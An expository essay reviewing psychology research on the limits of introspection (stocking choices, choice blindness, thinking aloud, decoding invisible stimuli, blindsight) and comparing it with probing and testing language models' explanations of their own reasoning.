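The chick sexers left out much of what they knew, but what they did say, such as that males look "round", was roughly right. People also give fluent but false explanations of their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people do not explain their behaviour by observing their own minds. Someone who enjoyed a party might say that they liked the people there. On this view, they have asked why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and checked only that the people they most dislike weren't there. Their explanation is correct if that general answer happens to be right.

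### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their most famous study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

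Some of the people who denied that position influenced their choice may have been correct. About a quarter of people would have picked the pair on the right even if position had no effect, so the experiment shows that position affected the group but not which individuals it affected. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish.

Newell and Shanks object that position may not have caused the choices. Suppose shoppers examine the pairs from left to right and switch whenever the current pair seems at least as good as the best so far. With identical pairs, this rule favours the last one. A shopper could know the rule and truthfully deny caring about position. If shoppers chose this way, the interviewers asked for the wrong information, a fault Shanks and St. John also found in studies of implicit learning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025),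 a philosophical reply, argues more broadly that the stocking case tests whether people know what caused their decision, and that sceptics have confused this with introspection of the decision itself. That may defend introspection, but people who ask an expert or a model for an explanation usually want the causes.

People can also be wrong about what helped them solve a problem. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be no help, and all of them credited that hint and denied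 that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later name a detergent. On average, memorising the relevant pairs raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers in other ways, for instance by saying that Tide was the best-known brand. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. However, nobody reported an influence for some words, while for others the number of people reporting one was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced, so admitting an influence was no better evidence of awareness than denying it.

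### Comparing an explanation with a stranger's guess

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people were relying on common theories by having participants read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not read the application said how such details would influence someone. The table shows the correlations across the five details.

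| Judgement | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants' reports about intelligence were accurate, but so were the observers' guesses, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This applies the test for privileged information to people. Song and colleagues compared language models with their near-copies for much the same reason.

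The test was sound, but a correlation across only five points is so imprecise that even 0.11 is compatible with fairly accurate reports. Each participant also read only one version of the application, so the researchers knew the real effects only as group averages. A participant who responded unusually to the spilled coffee, and correctly said so, would have looked inaccurate.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

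Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. It lets researchers catch individuals giving false explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

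Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including swaps they later said they had noticed, the total was at most 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

Raters judged the reasons people gave for swapped faces to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for real choices. Some people confabulated, praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so they had kept some information about that choice. A listener could not have told these two kinds of reason apart by the speaker's confidence.

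The swapped-photograph result doesn't show that people also invent reasons for their real choices, although Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility. A person holding a photograph has strong evidence that they chose it, and may be honestly trying to explain why. Claude usually disowned the word "bread" when Lindsey inserted it into its side of a conversation, but this doesn't show that Claude introspects better than people do, because an irrelevant word is easier to notice than a swapped face.

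### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in 1980 with a model of which reports to trust. They proposed that people can report information while they are attending to it, because it is then in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud can say "144" on reaching that intermediate result. Saying it may slow them down but shouldn't change how they multiply. They may also remember some steps just after finishing. But when asked why they did something, people may have to infer the answer, because it can depend on information they never attended to. Thinking aloud also misses steps that practice has made so automatic that they never reach short-term memory.

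Most of the sceptics' questions were the kind that produce unreliable reports. To report a position effect, a shopper would have to know what they would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order, and a single choice doesn't provide that information. The model does not imply that people remember their thoughts correctly, though. Later researchers found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective accounts of every task they tested, and recommended checking reports against other evidence instead of relying on theory.

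Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made such a check for each person separately. More than 700 people made 100 choices each between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. In the standard model of such choices, people give each attribute a weight $w_i$, multiply it by the option's score $x_i$, and choose the option with the higher total:

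$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2. A home that scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen gets 0.75, and one that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen gets 0.575, so the person should choose the larger home. Someone who gave size the same weight but the kitchen 0.5 would choose the other. From 100 choices, the researchers could estimate each person's weights and compare them with the weights that person reported.

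The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about how they combined the attributes. The researchers tested for three shortcuts, such as counting every relevant attribute equally, and between 35 and 47 per cent of people correctly reported which ones they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

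Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with observers, and this time the choosers did better. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for describing them accurately, but the observers' average correlation was still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers must have had some information that the observers lacked, but they may not have got it from watching themselves choose. Someone who already knows that they hate small homes can report a high weight for size without any introspection. The researchers found no sign that experience with such choices made people more accurate, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they accept that they have not ruled it out.

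These results are compatible with the older ones because the tasks differed. Here, people saw the attributes in a table, had to wait seven seconds before choosing, and knew to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody had listed the stockings' position as an attribute for the stocking shoppers. People seem to report considerations they deliberately weigh much better than influences they never noticed, as Ericsson and Simon's model predicts.

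### A classifier for what people cannot see

Asking more carefully may not help people report influences they never noticed. Neuroscientists can instead train a classifier on brain scans, the closest human counterpart of a probe. Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, used one to read the orientation of stripes that people could not see.

Four people in a scanner were shown striped patterns tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. The stripes appeared for 17 milliseconds at a time, between much longer flashes of a masking pattern. After 15 seconds of the same tilt, participants pressed a button to say which way the stripes had leaned. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time, which is chance. A linear classifier was trained on activity in 100 voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain, in the primary visual cortex, or V1. It identified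 the tilt correctly from a single new scan about 57 per cent of the time. A similar classifier reached about 80 per cent for visible stripes.

Making people guess is a good way to meet the best-question test, because they can use even a very faint impression without describing it. But a score near chance may only mean the test was too small to detect a weak ability. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* (Stein, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier studies for using as few as four to eight people and often testing awareness in fewer trials than they used for scanning.

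In one study, 43 people viewed masked faces and houses and had to guess what was shown on every trial. With the strongest mask, the data favoured pure guessing over some ability to discriminate by about four to one. Even so, faces and houses produced distinguishable activity in V1 and in a higher visual area that responds to objects. Evidence for such a difference was weak in the areas most specialised for faces and places.

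Researchers disagree about how far such information travels in the brain. Haynes and Rees could decode the invisible stripes reliably only from V1. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* found information about unseen images only in some higher areas. Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, report it in visual and fronto-parietal regions, even in people who could not tell whether the unseen images showed living things. The studies used different images and analyses, so their results may differ more because of their methods than because of how the brain works.

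### Acting on what one denies seeing

Decoding the stripes doesn't show that they influenced anything the participants did. Blindsight is better evidence that unreported information can guide action. Some people with damage to V1 say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied one such patient, D.B., who could still point to lights in that area and tell an X from an O when pressed to guess. He was surprised to learn how well he had done.

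Blindsight passes the test of use, because the information guides the patient's pointing. It fails the best-question test if a guess counts as an answer, since asking the patient to guess elicits the information. His denial is still evidence about what he experiences. People may also deny seeing something out of caution. Stein and colleagues found that when healthy people said they had seen nothing under a weaker mask, they could still tell faces from houses at a level equivalent to about 73 per cent correct. Some had probably glimpsed something and not thought it worth reporting. Sceptics about blindsight suspect that patients likewise have faint, abnormal vision that they don't report.

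### Information for the experimenter or for the brain

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues against the common inference from results like these that the brain probably represents any information researchers can decode from its activity. The inference seems reasonable because some part of the brain must be able to read any code the brain uses. A linear classifier seems to stand in for that part because it adds up weighted signals, roughly as a single neuron could.

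Decoding may not show what the brain uses, because a linear classifier uses any difference in activity it can find. V1 represents orientation, but its neurons are grouped by preferred orientation on a finer scale than a typical voxel can resolve. Nobody is sure why decoding works there. Haynes and Rees favour the explanation that voxels happen to contain slightly more neurons of one preference than another. The classifier may instead use a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. It would then get the right answer from something other than the brain's own code for orientation.

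A decoder can easily find information that a system doesn't use. For example, a system might store the digits 0 to 9 in ten separate units and never use binary, but a linear classifier could still find the last binary digit by adding the units for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation of this kind, which decoded binary representations from decimal features.

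Trusting only the brain regions where decoding works best can mislead. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from V1 than from MT, an area that specialises in motion and where most neurons respond to direction. Poor decoding can also mislead. In monkeys, single-neuron recordings show that certain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, yet researchers could not decode identity from scans of the same areas.

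A better reply connects the decoded information to behaviour. In a shape-discrimination task, Williams and colleagues decoded the category of a shape from both early visual areas and a higher object area. The information was clearer when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes, but only in the higher area. This suggests that people relied on the higher area, though Ritchie and colleagues point out that information can correlate with behaviour without driving it. An early area might hold information that later areas convert into a usable form.

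They prefer evidence that also fits a psychological model of the decision. A linear classifier draws a boundary between two categories, and the distance of an activity pattern $x$ from that boundary is

$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset. If people decide in a similar way, they should be faster when $d$ is large, because the case is clearer. Carlson, Ritchie and others found this pattern when people categorised objects. It is harder to explain by an accidental difference that only the classifier can exploit, though Ritchie and colleagues do not regard it as sufficient proof. It remains a correlation, and a direct test would have to change the activity and see whether the decision changed.

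### How far the comparison with models goes

The objection to decoding applies equally to probes of models, but brain scans are also imprecise. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, pooled over very many neurons and about two seconds. Researchers can record every activation in a model exactly and repeat the same run as often as they like, so imprecise measurement cannot explain a probe's failure.

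Researchers can also change any of those numbers and observe the effect, as they did by replacing Claude's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Electrodes can stimulate groups of neurons in animals and in some surgical patients, but nobody can produce a chosen pattern of activity across a whole human brain area. Altering a model is an imperfect test, because it can produce activations that would never occur naturally.

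Researchers can repeat a choice under conditions that no human experiment allows, even without examining the model's internals. They could offer a model the four pairs of stockings in all 24 possible orders and find out whether position affected that particular model's choice. Unlike a shopper, the model would not remember the earlier offers. Karvonen and colleagues used this advantage when they renamed a function's parameters to find out why a model kept making the same mistake.

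Ericsson and Simon's distinction applies less well to language models. They treated thinking aloud as a report on a process that would have happened in much the same way in silence. But the text a model writes before its answer becomes input to the rest of its computation, and in *Thinking to Recall* even meaningless filler helped models recall facts. Such text can therefore help a model reach the right answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

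The explanation that people apply common theories to themselves fits Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 very well. Because those theories are about people, a person who applies one will often be right by luck. A language model that learned the same theory from human writing may be describing a method that only humans use.
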